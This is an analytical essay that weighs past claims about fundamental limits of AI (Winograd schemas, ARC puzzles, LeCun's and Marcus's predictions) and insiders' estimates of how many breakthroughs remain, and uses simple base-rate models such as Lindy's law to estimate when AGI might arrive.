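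Human failures also affect how to read a time horizon. METR sets the length of most tasks by averaging only the times of people who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks isn't necessarily less reliable than a person, since many people would fail at them too. Kinniment and colleagues tested skilled people on coding and optimization tasks and found that models usually match or beat them.

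Those people were mostly graduates of leading universities with about five years of experience, but they were new to each task, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says professionals who already know a project would need less time. METR's tests don't include professionals like the bookkeeper, who has prepared the same client's reports for a year and knows its exceptions. She probably makes fewer mistakes on those reports than a contractor would.

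## How earlier claims of fundamental limits turned out

Agents still make mistakes on work that an experienced bookkeeper gets right almost every time. People who expect developers to fix this soon often point to earlier gaps that closed after critics had called them permanent. Amodei, for example, recalls critics saying that networks couldn't handle meaning or couldn't reason. But sixty years of predictions about AI include failures by both skeptics and optimists, so the argument depends on which cases one picks.

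### Deciding which claims count

A fair count of these claims needs rules that don't depend on how the claims turned out. A claim should count only if a named person made it on a known date and others can check it. It should also describe a limit of an approach, such as learning from text, and not just a shortcoming of the models available at the time.

These conditions exclude much of what critics say. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that nobody had really succeeded in getting a machine to represent the visual world by watching video. This described the state of the field, so it doesn't count. He also said he didn't think anyone could make a machine intelligent "purely from text". That claim names an approach, but he didn't say what result would prove him wrong.

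LeCun then gave an example that meets every condition. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed no text in the world explained this, and said that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it.

His later statements are harder to judge. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. As well as being scaled up, today's leading models have gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so if one reached human level, he could say that scaling alone had not produced it.

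### Gaps that closed

The best-documented case concerns pronouns. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big," it refers to the suitcase. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed testing computers on such pairs, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Because changing one word reverses the answer, a program that always chooses the nearest noun does no better than chance. In Winograd's own example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one version and advocated it in the other. Levesque and his co-authors called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the changed word could settle who "they" were, and expected that a large collection of English text "would likely not help much".

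For several years they seemed to be right. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% of the answers right, where guessing gets 50%, according to the contest's web page, also called *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two years later, systems built on BERT, an early pretrained Transformer, did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. Between May and November 2019, the best accuracy on the standard set of questions rose from 72.5% to 90.1%, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The new systems had learned from large amounts of text, with some further training on similar questions. The scores up to 2018 had shown almost no progress, even though most of the solution already existed by then.

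By 2023, about a year after LeCun gave his example of the table, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could say what would happen to the object. The interview transcript now includes an explanation of the example, so his original wording is no longer much of a test, but models also handle new variations on it. LeCun had underestimated how much a network can infer from texts that never state a fact directly.

In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, published a list of GPT-2's failures. He had given it sentences to complete about everyday situations, such as what happens when someone stacks kindling and logs in a fireplace and drops matches on them. GPT-2 did not produce the obvious answer, that a fire starts. Marcus blamed the method, arguing that a system that predicts words doesn't build a model of the situation the words describe. Later that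 year GPT-3, a much larger network of nearly the same design, got many of the prompts right, and by 2023 such questions were easy for the leading models. This is the clearest example of scale closing a gap that a critic had attributed to the method.

François Chollet's record is more mixed. In 2019 he introduced ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. He wrote that no existing machine learning technique, deep learning included, seemed able to do this. He later argued that larger language models wouldn't solve the puzzles either, because they mostly apply memorized patterns. GPT-4o, a very large model, scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Models that answer without reasoning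 still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026. So Chollet was right about larger models, but a changed method closed the gap within five years.

He and his colleagues at ARC Prize have since made the test harder twice. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in 2026. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, opened in March 2026. ARC Prize had expected that even when AI solved a game, it might need far more moves than a person to work out the rules. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves as its human baseline. The expectation lasted until September, when GPT-6 Astra, using software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, needed 51.7% fewer moves per level than that baseline on average. The expectation doesn't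 meet the conditions for a fundamental limit, though, because ARC Prize was comparing people with AI in general and hadn't identified a flaw in one approach.

Some early failures on these games came from the way people ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks of points and lines. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarize its history when it grew long. In August NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The scores from spring therefore partly reflected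 the software around the language models, rather than a limit of the models themselves.

The most dramatic reversal has been in original mathematics, where AI has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open since the 1970s, and solved a Millennium Prize problem. These proofs refute the popular claim that language models only recombine what they have read. But it is hard to find a skeptical claim about original mathematics that meets the conditions. The popular claim has no single author or date, and many people made it without naming a theorem that would change their minds. Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries, but he didn't define a real discovery.

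### Gaps that stayed open

Catastrophic forgetting is the oldest case that is still partly open. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 as a problem with the way networks store what they learn. Thirty-seven years later, developers still mostly work around it by retraining.

Adversarial examples have also outlasted many attempts to remove them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image classifier can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. The same altered picture often fooled other networks that had trained on different data, so the weakness wasn't specific to one network. Researchers have since made classifiers harder to fool, but they are still far less robust than human vision. Language models have a similar weakness, in that hostile text on a web page can change what an agent does.

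In the 2022 interview, LeCun listed continual learning and adversarial problems among topics he considered useful but not fundamental. He expected them to become "obsolete or useless or easy" once machines could learn predictive models of the world. Patel now considers continual learning the main obstacle. Experts disagree about which problem is fundamental, and the most common choice changes every few years.

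LeCun returned to physical skills in 2024, asking why systems that seem smart can't learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher "in one shot" like a 10-year-old (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). He thought a missing type of learning or architecture was holding back both household robots and "level five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can. Both predictions still stand. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, but only in areas it has prepared. Robots have tidied kitchens that weren't in their training data, but slowly, with mistakes, and after learning from far more than one demonstration. However, the predictions are less than three years old, and the one about Winograd schemas also looked safe after three years.

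In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a wager on five things AI would not do by 2029. Two of them were working as a competent cook in any kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Agents have since come much closer to the second, but finishing half of 27-hour tasks isn't reliable, so the wording still favors Marcus. These predictions are unusually easy to check, but they concern what any AI will do by a certain year rather than the limits of one approach.

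The table lists the eight claims that meet the conditions, followed by two that don't.

| Claim | Made in | Status in December 2026 | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks lose old learning when they learn something new (McCloskey and Cohen) | 1989 | Partly open | |
| Text statistics can't settle Winograd schemas (Levesque and colleagues) | 2012 | Closed in 2019 | Pretrained Transformers |
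| Tiny changes fool image classifiers of many kinds (Szegedy and colleagues) | 2013 | Open | |
| Existing machine learning can't solve ARC puzzles (Chollet) | 2019 | Closed in 2024 | Reasoning models |
| Predicting words doesn't produce everyday understanding (Marcus's list) | 2020 | Closed by 2023 | Larger language models |
| Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table (LeCun) | 2022 | Closed by 2023 | Larger language models, trained to answer questions |
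| Cars that drive anywhere need a missing kind of learning (LeCun) | 2024 | Open | |
| Robots that pick up housework in one shot need it too (LeCun) | 2024 | Open | |
| *AI will need more moves than people in unfamiliar games (ARC Prize)* | 2026 | Closed in 2026 | A newer model that kept its reasoning |
| *Language models can't do original mathematics (many people)* | Various | Closed in 2026 | Reasoning models |

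### What optimists promised

Optimistic predictions are easier to check because they usually include a date. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years late. The theorem was 28 years late if one counts a computer's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, and 58 years late if the results of 2026 were the first to qualify. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still can't.

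Recent promises have been little more accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now matches radiologists at spotting some specific abnormalities, yet American programs offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. In April 2019 Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. On a strict reading, Douglas's forecast for continual learning in 2026 will also have failed in a few weeks.

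None of these six promises was kept on time, but people repeat these examples because they failed. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000. He extrapolated from the measured improvement of chess programs, whereas Simon and Newell had no such trend to use. One success doesn't prove that this method works, but it fits the distinction between gaps with a measured trend of improvement and gaps that still need a discovery.

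The promises about radiology and driving also went wrong in a similar way. Machines became good at recognizing tumors in scans and steering on ordinary streets, which researchers could test, long before they could take over the whole job of a radiologist or driver. The skeptics in the table made the opposite mistake of underestimating how soon machines would pass a particular test. So someone could be right that AI will pass nearly every test in a few years and still be wrong about when it will replace the bookkeeper.

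### How the score depends on the rules

The same ten skeptical claims can support very different conclusions, depending on which are counted and what qualifies as closing a gap.

| Rule | Closed | Not closed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 6 | 4 |
| Only the eight that meet the conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Those eight, but the approach the critic doubted must have closed the gap | 3 | 5 |
| Those eight, but a larger version of a method already in use must have closed it | 2 | 6 |
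| Only those made by 2020, which have had at least six years to fail | 3 | 2 |
| Only those about lasting learning or acting in the physical world | 0 | 3 |

Whether these claims were wrong depends largely on whether they allowed for new methods. Systems that learned from text did solve Winograd schemas, which the critics had thought implausible, but those systems relied on the Transformer, which appeared five years after the claim. Chollet was wrong if his claim was about deep learning, since OpenAI's o3 is still a deep learning system, but right if it was about making pretrained models larger. His case fits the view that at least one further method is needed better than the view that scale is enough. It also suggests that the missing method can arrive soon after progress stalls.

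Marcus might claim some credit for the latest results, since he has long argued that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules. ARC Prize found that Astra played by writing the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a compact notation that it invented as it played. But Astra learned to do this in training, without a hand-built symbolic system, which is how optimists expect such abilities to appear.

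The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it seems that today's gaps are different from earlier ones. The comparison is partly circular, because the gaps people worry about now are the ones that haven't closed. Someone making the same table in 2018 could have put Winograd schemas and ARC-style reasoning in the last row, labeled it "common sense and abstraction," and also found that nothing had closed. Forgetting is better evidence of a hard problem, because it has remained unsolved for 37 years even though researchers worked on it for much of that time.

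The list of closed gaps is also skewed toward famous cases. People still share LeCun's example because it failed so quickly, and few would remember it if GPT-4 had got the question wrong. Old papers must contain many skeptical claims that turned out to be correct but that nobody has a reason to repeat, so a list of well-known cases probably makes skeptics look worse than they were. The list of optimists has the same bias.

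### Passing the test without the ability

Several researchers warned early on that a computer might pass the Winograd test without understanding anything. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Another researcher thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. The first program to do much better than chance came from a graduate student, Vid Kocijan.

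In a later history of the challenge, Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and others admit that the result went against their expectations but conclude that Hofstadter was right. They say they had assumed without good reason that because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to as well. A system trained on thousands of similar sentences may be able to use what it knows about sizes and containers only to work out pronouns. The result therefore disproved the skeptical claim that text statistics couldn't pass the test, while confirming the skeptical claim that passing it would prove little.

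This is a reasonable account of the systems of 2019, which were trained for one kind of question, but it is much less convincing for current models. Kocijan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a better test might require a system to give free-form answers about a long document or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Assistants now do both every day. Whether they use common sense to do so is still open to argument, but the answer would make little difference to an employer if the work gets done.

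Changing a test after a machine passes it can be fair. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't contradict itself when it later said that Astra is not AGI. It points out that each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. It also defines AGI as learning any skill as efficiently as a person, and the number of moves measures only one kind of efficiency. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

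To address this objection, forecasters can decide now what they would accept as closing the gaps in memory and on-the-job learning, and choose a test close to the job itself, as Patel does with his video editor.

### What base rate the record supports

A simple count treats a claim from 1989 and one from 2024 alike, although the older one has had far more time to fail. One way to correct for this is to divide the number of gaps that closed by the total time that all of them were open. The eight claims that meet the conditions add up to about 72 years, in which four gaps closed. That is a rate of λ = 4/72, or about 0.056 a year. If the rate were constant, the chance that a given gap closes within three years would be

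1 − e^(−3λ) ≈ 15%

Forgetting accounts for 37 of the 72 years, and without it the chance rises to 29%. The estimate also rests on only four closures. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% range would be 4% to 35% with forgetting and 9% to 58% without it. They aren't, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* takes a different route. It accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how soon one might arrive. Its answer relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has gone on for *a* years will probably go on for about as long again. In this case, what has gone on is the wait since the last advance of a similar size. The chance that the next one arrives within *t* years is then

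*t* / (*t* + *a*)

The Transformer appeared nine years ago, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. The essay concludes that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far off, since many people who think language models are enough expect AGI to take about as long. It also argues that developers could scale up a new method quickly, because they already have the computing power.

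The result depends heavily on the size of the missing advance. Khoja and Hiscott think that continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the reasoning models of 2024. With *a* equal to 2, the formula gives a 60% chance of an advance that large within three years. But this is the chance of *any* advance of that size, which may not be the one continual learning needs. Deep learning, the Transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback and reasoning models all arrived after McCloskey and Cohen described forgetting, and none of them solved it.

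Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough correction. It estimates the chance of success on the next try as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), after *k* successes in *n* tries. With no successes in four tries, the next advance would have a one in six chance of curing forgetting. Multiplying that by 60% gives about a 10% chance of a cure within three years from the next advance alone, toward the low end of the range from the skeptics' record. This is probably too pessimistic, because the people behind those four advances weren't trying to cure forgetting, and several companies now are.

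So the record doesn't provide a dependable base rate for continual learning or reliability. It is more informative about tests with short, checkable answers. All four qualifying gaps that closed were of this kind, and each closed within seven years. The exception is adversarial examples, where someone designs the question to make the system fail. A prediction that no language model will ever pass a test with short, checkable answers is therefore likely to be wrong, unless an opponent writes the questions. Predictions of the year in which AI will take over a whole job have an even worse record.

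## How many breakthroughs insiders think remain, and how long they would take

Past predictions don't help much in estimating how many breakthroughs remain, but several people who run AI companies have given a number. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has done so most often, and he usually says one or two.

### What Hassabis has said

Hassabis told Axios that AGI would take "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" on top of scaling, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of the interview. He gave three more estimates in January 2026. On a Davos panel, he spoke of "one or two missing ingredients", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In a Bloomberg interview, he allowed for "maybe a small handful, less than five", according to the summary *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He was most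 careful in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, where he said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would side with those who expect one or two big innovations.

He told Kantrowitz that models lack continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what matters, and long-term planning. He told Bloomberg that they also lack consistency, world models and the creativity to ask new scientific questions. He presumably expects a single breakthrough to supply several of these seven abilities, since he thinks only one or two breakthroughs are needed. That is plausible for memory and learning, which depend on each other, but less so for scientific creativity.

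He has discussed continual learning in the most detail. He wants to combine the self-play methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero with large language models. He wants a model that changes as it learns about its user, instead of one that only has the user's data in its context window. In January he said that nobody had solved this.

Hassabis has changed his predicted dates for AGI much more than his list of remaining breakthroughs. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years, though he also gave it a 50% chance by 2030. In April he thought it very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that his estimate was three to five years by June and two to three in October. Over those nine months, the earliest date in his range moved up by about two years and the latest by about six. He doesn't appear to have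 given a new count of breakthroughs with the new date, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

The Chinese report attributes the October change partly to results at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs. Better drug design is good evidence that AI can speed up science, but weak evidence that a model will soon be able to keep learning while in use.

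### What others have said

In November 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made remarks in Cambridge that led the critic Gary Marcus to write, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, that Altman now agreed with him. But by January 2025, Altman was "confident we know how to build AGI", TIME reported. Late that year, he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central.

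In February 2026 Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or come very close. A few days later he called this a spiritual statement and said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but no big one, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. About a month later, he bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that AGI depends on such an architecture, but Altman didn't say that AGI requires one.

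Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about history, because Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the beginning. Brockman also described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept. His launch remark implies that little or nothing is missing, but he didn't name a result that would show he was wrong.

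Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, told Patel in October 2023 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He said models lacked episodic memory, the ability to remember particular events, among other things, but he saw a fairly clear path to fixing most of their shortcomings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI has already arrived. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel, who helped make AGI a field of research, told Musser that Astra, which he had been using, still lacked a creative spark.

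| Speaker | Date | Breakthroughs still needed | What was missing | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | October 2023 | No number | Episodic memory, among other things | No new count found |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | None mentioned | Nothing named | Revised in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | One or two, and fewer than five | Continual learning, memory, planning, consistency, creativity | Shorter dates, no new count |
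| Sam Altman | February 2026 | Many medium-sized ones | Nothing named | Bet on a big new architecture a month later |
| Greg Brockman | September 2026 | None mentioned | Nothing named | |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | September 2026 | None | Nothing | Same view as in 2023 |
| Ben Goertzel | September 2026 | No number | A creative spark | |

Amodei thinks models may need no new method, which puts his count of remaining breakthroughs close to Agüera y Arcas's, but he uses a much more demanding standard. Sutskever and Karpathy think important research remains but don't give a number.

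### Why the counts are hard to compare

These people don't mean the same thing by a breakthrough. Hassabis has meant an advance on the scale of the Transformer, while Khoja and Hiscott have meant one on the scale of the first reasoning models. Altman's "medium-sized" breakthroughs could be smaller still, so his "a lot" and Hassabis's "one or two" might describe the same amount of remaining work.

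They also define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hassabis wants a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or style of painting, and he includes control of a body. He has proposed training a model only on what people knew around 1910 and checking whether it could come up with general relativity. Kanchwala calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The bookkeeper's assistant could do its whole job and still fail this test. So some of what Hassabis counts as missing may not matter for most jobs, although memory, consistency and learning do.

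Most of the speakers also benefit from the answers they give. Brockman was launching a product when he welcomed the AGI era. Altman held no OpenAI shares in August 2025, according to Fortune, but his company depends on investors who expect something like AGI. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term for commercial gain", but his own answer suits Google too. He presents DeepMind's large research staff as its advantage, and that staff is most valuable if one or two discoveries remain. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 partly on the promise that AI will transform drug discovery. People on the other side have interests too. LeCun and Sutton have founded companies to build something other than language models, and Marcus has spent years arguing that scaling would fail.

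Academic researchers generally have less money at stake. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus cites a survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which the vast majority of them doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI. But that answer doesn't show whether they expect to need one more discovery or ten.

### Why needing a new paradigm needn't mean a long wait

Even if insiders agreed on how many breakthroughs remain, that wouldn't establish when they would happen. In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to get from a count to a date with an estimate based on Lindy's law.

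Alexander treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks how far back the common ancestor of today's language models and a future AGI lies. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects language models, so on his view the field went wrong with the Transformer in 2017 and needs a replacement about as important. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning.

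A short argument shows where the formula behind his forecast comes from. Let *T* be the whole time between two advances, and *a* the part that has already passed. If we have no idea where we are in the interval, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. We will wait more than *t* further years only if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is

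*a* / (*a* + *t*)

For the Transformer, *a* is 9, so the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is 9/(9 + *t*). That chance is 75% when *t* is 3, which gives his 25% chance of an advance within three years, but the median wait is nine years. For an advance as big as deep learning, *a* is 16, so the median wait is 16 years.

The medians weaken Alexander's comparison with people who trust language models. His three to five years is the early end of the range for a new paradigm, and the same rule gives an even chance only after nine to sixteen years. People who trust language models mostly give three to five years as their central estimate. His argument is a good answer to anyone who rules out AGI this decade, but it doesn't show that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should expect it about as soon as people who trust language models do.

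He also argues that companies have little reason to risk money on other approaches while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already have, and progress would resume after a few months of confusion. This assumes that one of the alternatives works. Companies have already been trying other ways to get models to learn on the job for some time, and they still haven't solved the problem.

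### How far to trust the rule

Another of Alexander's essays, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends Lindy's law for cases of true ignorance. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers would be foolish to expect an eruption that afternoon, and Lindy's law puts the chance of one in the coming year at about 1 in 100,000.

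Forecasters know much more than that about AI. In 2009, the latest landmark on Alexander's list was the multilayer perceptron of 1967, so the rule would have given a 1 in 43 chance, or about 2%, of an advance within a year. Alexander dates deep learning to the next year. One surprise doesn't refute the rule, but a forecaster who had noticed that graphics chips were making networks much cheaper to train would have had good reason to give a higher chance. The rule also gives a 10% chance that nothing as important as the Transformer will appear for another 81 years, which is implausibly high for a field with so many researchers and so much money.

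Alexander partly accepts this objection. He thinks the rule overstates the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will increasingly help them. Even if the remaining discoveries are harder to find, he says, growth in a field usually offsets the added difficulty and keeps the time between advances about constant.

The intervals between landmarks on Alexander's own list aren't constant. After 1967 the next landmark took 43 years, and the ones after that took 7, 5 and 2. AI research may really have sped up that much, or smaller advances may be more likely to make the list if they are recent. Alexander includes chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) but leaves out the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a network. Including it would split the 43-year gap into 19 and 24 years, and would suggest that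 deep learning was delayed partly by slow computers rather than by a missing idea.

### If more than one advance is missing

Lindy's law covers one wait, whereas Hassabis allows for two missing breakthroughs and at the outside four. For several in a row, it is simpler to assume that advances arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Alexander's list has four since 2010, or about one every four years. (That is slightly generous, since the count starts with an advance.) Over *t* years the expected number is *m* = *t*/4, and the chance of getting at least *k* of them is

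1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + … + *m*^(*k*−1)/(*k* − 1)!)

Over five years *m* is 1.25. The chance of at least one advance is then about 71%, of at least two 36%, of at least three 13% and of at least four 4%. Small differences between the insiders' counts therefore matter, because success by late 2031 is more than five times as likely if one breakthrough is missing as if three are.

Hassabis's January figures fit this calculation quite well. He gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, and if one and two missing breakthroughs were equally likely, the chance of finding them all within five years would be about 53%. His October date is harder to reconcile with two missing breakthroughs. For an even chance of finding both within two and a half years, breakthroughs would have to come every 18 months on average. If only one is missing, the required rate is one every 3.6 years, which is close to the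 past rate. So either he now thinks less is missing, or he expects breakthroughs to come much faster than they have since 2010.

The calculation assumes that the advances come one after another, which may make its estimate too low, because separate teams could work on memory, planning and reliability at the same time. If three problems each had their own average wait of four years, the chance of solving all three within five years would be 36% instead of 13%. The calculation also assumes that every advance is one of those needed, which may make its estimate too high, since none of the four advances on the list solved catastrophic forgetting.

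### Whether AI can shorten the wait

Altman is betting on a new architecture and expects current models to help find it. Such help looks valuable, given METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The table shows how much a change of pace would affect the chance of success within five years.

| Average wait for a useful advance | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
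|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years (only half of past advances would have helped) | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 4 years (the past pace) | 71% | 36% | 13% |
| 3 years (AI doubles the speed of half the work) | 81% | 50% | 23% |
| 2 years (AI doubles the speed of all the work) | 92% | 71% | 46% |

METR measured the gain on tasks with clear goals, so the last row applies only if searching for a new learning method is like those tasks. OpenAI's November success rates for monitoring training runs and writing model-serving code don't help much here, because neither task is much like inventing a method.

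Greenblatt argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that the two kinds of work are fairly similar. A developer can have a model practice research by training small networks on a few chips, and reward it when those networks reach a target error sooner. He thinks this is in some ways easier to learn from than mathematics, because someone trying to double the speed of training can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is. Improvements to training also tend to add up without interfering with one another.

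Patel's counterexample was the discovery of scaling laws. The idea eventually helped OpenAI train GPT-4, but a researcher first had to decide to study how size and data trade off, and design the experiments. No quickly measured score would have rewarded those first steps. Greenblatt answered that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does, and that anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes. But an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to think of. Patel also suspected that researchers would have used up the easy ideas by 2030.

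Greenblatt's best evidence is the history of reasoning models. He thinks OpenAI could probably have trained GPT-3 to reason at length and got interesting results in mathematics, years before anyone released such a model. Many researchers were working on reasoning in 2022, but in his view bugs, badly chosen settings and too little computing power to compensate for them held the work back. If he is right, engineering problems caused much of the delay, and AI is now very good at engineering.

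The same may be true of learning on the job. Patel thinks several known methods should work, and if one of them mainly needs careful tuning, automated research could shorten the wait greatly. It would help less if Sutton is right that networks need a new way of learning from the start, because AI would then have to find the idea as well. Greenblatt says current models can match mediocre machine learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers don't contribute much. Once AI matches the best researchers, he expects about four or five years' worth of progress in one year. At the past pace of landmark advances, that would mean roughly one a year.

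At Davos, Amodei named chip manufacturing and model training time as steps that AI can't necessarily speed up. Hassabis thought AI might improve itself without human help in coding and mathematics, but that some messier fields "may need AGI itself" first. If the missing learning method belongs to one of those fields, automated research may not find it before AGI arrives.

New learning methods are easy to test on a small scale. An AI researcher could try thousands of ways to teach a small network a hundred tasks in sequence, score each by how much the network still remembers, and have results within days. But a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one after months of varied work, where the damage from each update can be too small to measure. Many AI researchers could run these longer trials in parallel, but a six-month trial would still take six months unless they found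 a faster test that predicted its result.
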